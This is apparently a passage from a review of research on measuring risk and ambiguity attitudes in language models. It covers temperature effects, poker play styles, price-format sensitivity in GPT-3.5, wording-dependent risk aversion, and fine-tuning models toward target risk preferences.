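An earlier write-up, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, in one place gives a slope of −48.0 for GPT-4o on the urns. This is a quarter too steep, because the code divides a covariance computed with n − 1 by a variance computed with n, and there are only five temperatures. The write-up also concludes that the choice of model matters more than the task, but the later paper is rightly more cautious. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about −36, so it would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's.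 The results for Claude are therefore inconclusive about whether temperature affects it.

Random sampling could explain much of the decline in GPT-4o's sensitivity at high temperatures. If temperature only scaled the differences between the scores, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 would reduce the sensitivity by a third, from 84 to 56, close to the estimate of 52. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 would more than triple the sensitivity, but the estimate rose only to 107. Something else must limit the fit at low temperatures, perhaps the order of the options or the prior assumptions about s. Temperature also affected the written assessments, so the results do not show whether GPT-4o became less consistent in its choices or in its descriptions of the gambles.

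### Why sensitivity is not ambiguity aversion

Helzner warns that nothing can be learned about ambiguity aversion from these estimates, because the fitted rule does not distinguish it from pessimistic beliefs or noise. Suppose 60 of the urn's 90 balls are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and one gamble pays on black while another pays on yellow. A maxmin chooser might act as if black had only a 20 percent chance in the first gamble and yellow only a 20 percent chance in the second. Those beliefs are inconsistent, because the two chances should add up to two thirds.

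The fitted model allows the conflict because it can give every gamble its own beliefs. It estimates beliefs about each gamble's payouts from the language model's written assessment, using 32 numbers to describe each of only 30 gambles. Beliefs about black in one gamble therefore don't have to agree with beliefs about yellow in another. Ellsberg's paradox depends on such disagreement, so a strongly ambiguity-averse language model that chose consistently could get a very high s.

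The fitted rule does not use the stated ball counts either, even for the gambles without ambiguity. A high s therefore shows that choices follow some set of beliefs and utilities, but those beliefs may not match the actual odds. Helzner also pooled the three tiers, so the estimates can't show whether the models chose less consistently when they had less information about the odds. He proposes estimating each tier separately as a next step.

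Another weakness of applying the rule to language models is that it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which GPT-4o clearly violated in the investment task. If adding a bad gamble to a menu changed GPT-4o's choice between two better ones, the rule would probably count some of that change as noise and give a lower s.

### Poker players with different styles

Measured attitudes are more useful if they persist across settings. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, looked for such attitudes by having six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. They recorded how often each model voluntarily entered a hand and how often it raised the bet before the shared cards appeared.

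When all six seats at the table had the same model, the differences between models were large and held across 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent of hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro in between. The researchers then put one copy of each model at the same table. Four models did not significantly change their style, but GPT-5.4 became even more active and Gemini even more cautious, which widened the gap between the extremes.

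The models differed more in how they responded to higher stakes. The researchers raised the larger of the two forced bets in steps from 10 to 200 chips, while every player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly made fewer early raises, and Gemini hardly changed. A ranking of models by boldness at low stakes would therefore be a poor guide to how much each one adjusts as the stakes rise.

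The poker experiment is good evidence that models have recognisable habits in one game, but weaker evidence that those habits are risk preferences that would appear elsewhere. Whether to enter a hand depends on the cards, the opponents and the player's skill, and a cautious style can result from low estimates of the hand's chances of winning. Larger forced bets also put more money in the pot, so playing fewer hands in response is not necessarily prudent. The game does not isolate attitudes to ambiguity either, because players know the composition of the deck but not how their opponents will play, and they never choose between equal prizes at known and unknown odds.

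### A rational chooser until the prices look different

An older experiment shows how much a change of format can matter. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 25 decisions, each asking it to divide 100 points between two assets at varying prices. Each asset paid out with a probability of one half. Like Dembo and colleagues, they scored consistency by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the inconsistencies in its choices, with 1 as a perfect score.

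GPT-3.5 averaged 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people doing the same task. It also scored higher than people when dividing points between money now and later, between itself and someone else, and between meat and tomatoes. Its scores changed little when the temperature was raised to 0.5 or 1, or when the prompt asked it to act as an old or young person, a man or a woman, or someone with more or less education.

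The researchers then told the model how many points one unit cost, instead of how many units it could buy with one point. The available purchases were the same, but GPT-3.5's score dropped substantially. It also dropped when the model had to pick one of 11 options on the budget line instead of naming its own division of the points. Two of the researchers, Chen and Liu (2025), note in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, a column about the experiment, that people's scores fell much less. They suggest that the model may have had too little training on the less common formats.

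A model that spends all its points on whichever asset has the larger number beside it can look rational in one format and irrational in the other. A might be cheap and B expensive in one round, with the prices reversed in the next.

| Format | Numbers for A and B in round 1 | Numbers for A and B in round 2 | Purchases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per point | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 100 units of A, then 100 of B | 1 |
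| Points per unit | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 50 units of B, then 50 of A | 0.5 |

In the first format the model always buys the cheaper asset, as a risk-neutral investor would, and in the second it always buys the more expensive one. In each round it spends 100 points, although it could have bought what it chose in the other round for 50, and no sensible utility function can explain both choices. There is no evidence that GPT-3.5 used this rule. The example shows only that a near-perfect score does not establish that a model understood the choice.

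### Coherent in each format, different between formats

A model's choices can be consistent within every format and still change from one format to another. Researchers test for consistency within a format by checking whether some utility function explains all the choices made in it, and for consistency across formats by checking whether the same function also explains the choices made in the others.

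Buchanan and Foster provide the clearest case. They repeated the investment task with two other wordings, a terse layout and a neutral rephrasing in full sentences, and fitted this utility function to each:

utility = return − b × (return² + standard deviation²).

A positive b means risk aversion, and a larger b means more of it. The table gives the estimates for the seven open models.

| Model | Original wording | Terse layout | Neutral sentences |
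|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

With the original wording, b was also positive for all five commercial models, between about 0.004 and 0.007. For the open models, b stayed positive with every wording, but its size was much less stable. Llama 3.1 8B was the second most risk-averse open model with the original wording but almost risk-neutral with the terse layout.

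For example, a chooser with b above about 0.0057 prefers an investment with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 to one with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30. Llama 3.1 8B would therefore favour the safer investment with the original wording and the riskier one with the terse layout, and would be nearly indifferent with the neutral sentences.

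The model's choices were coherent within each of the first two formats. In both, the fitted function explained 89 percent of the variation in its scores, and at least 99 percent of its chains of preferences were consistent. But its risk aversion changed between the formats. The difference in b, about 0.009, was larger than the gap between the most and least risk-averse of the twelve models with the original wording.

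Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B, however, gave similar estimates in all three wordings, even though Gemma 4 always chose the same letter when the options were identical. Stability under one kind of change therefore does not guarantee stability under another. The reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* were barely sensitive to option order or to gains and losses, but those tests did not cover every kind of rewording.

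### Training a model towards a target

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude by training it so that the difference between its scores for two investments matched their difference in utility at a given value of b, the risk-aversion parameter. They used an almost risk-neutral target of 0.0001 and a more risk-averse target of 0.0045. On investments outside the training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These misses are small in practical terms. However, they are about 4.3 and 3.5 times the reported standard errors, which is inconsistent with the paper's statement that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals.

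Reaching the target did not by itself make the model's choices invariant. An earlier version of the training reached the near-neutral target, with a utility function that explained 99.97 percent of the variation, but a bad third option still strongly affected the model's choices (a score of 0.36, where higher means less affected). After the researchers added more training examples and penalties for favouring a position and for reacting to the third option, the score rose to 0.95. For the more risk-averse target, it rose from 0.59 to 0.80, still below the model's 0.92 before any of this training.

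The researchers tested the trained models on new investments but used the same kind of prompt, so it is unclear whether the attitudes would carry over to another wording. There is some reason to doubt it, because when Wang, Li and Chen earlier trained models on choices between lotteries, only part of the new attitude appeared in a questionnaire.

These results also affect comparisons between stages of training. In the study by Wang, Li and Chen, the prompt format changed along with the weights, and in Llama 3.1 8B a change of wording alone removed most of the measured risk aversion. A study of ambiguity would face the same problem. Suppose a base model's index of ambiguity aversion were 0.05 with one wording and 0.20 with another. An index of 0.15 for its Instruct version with a third wording would not show that post-training had changed the model's attitude to unknown odds.
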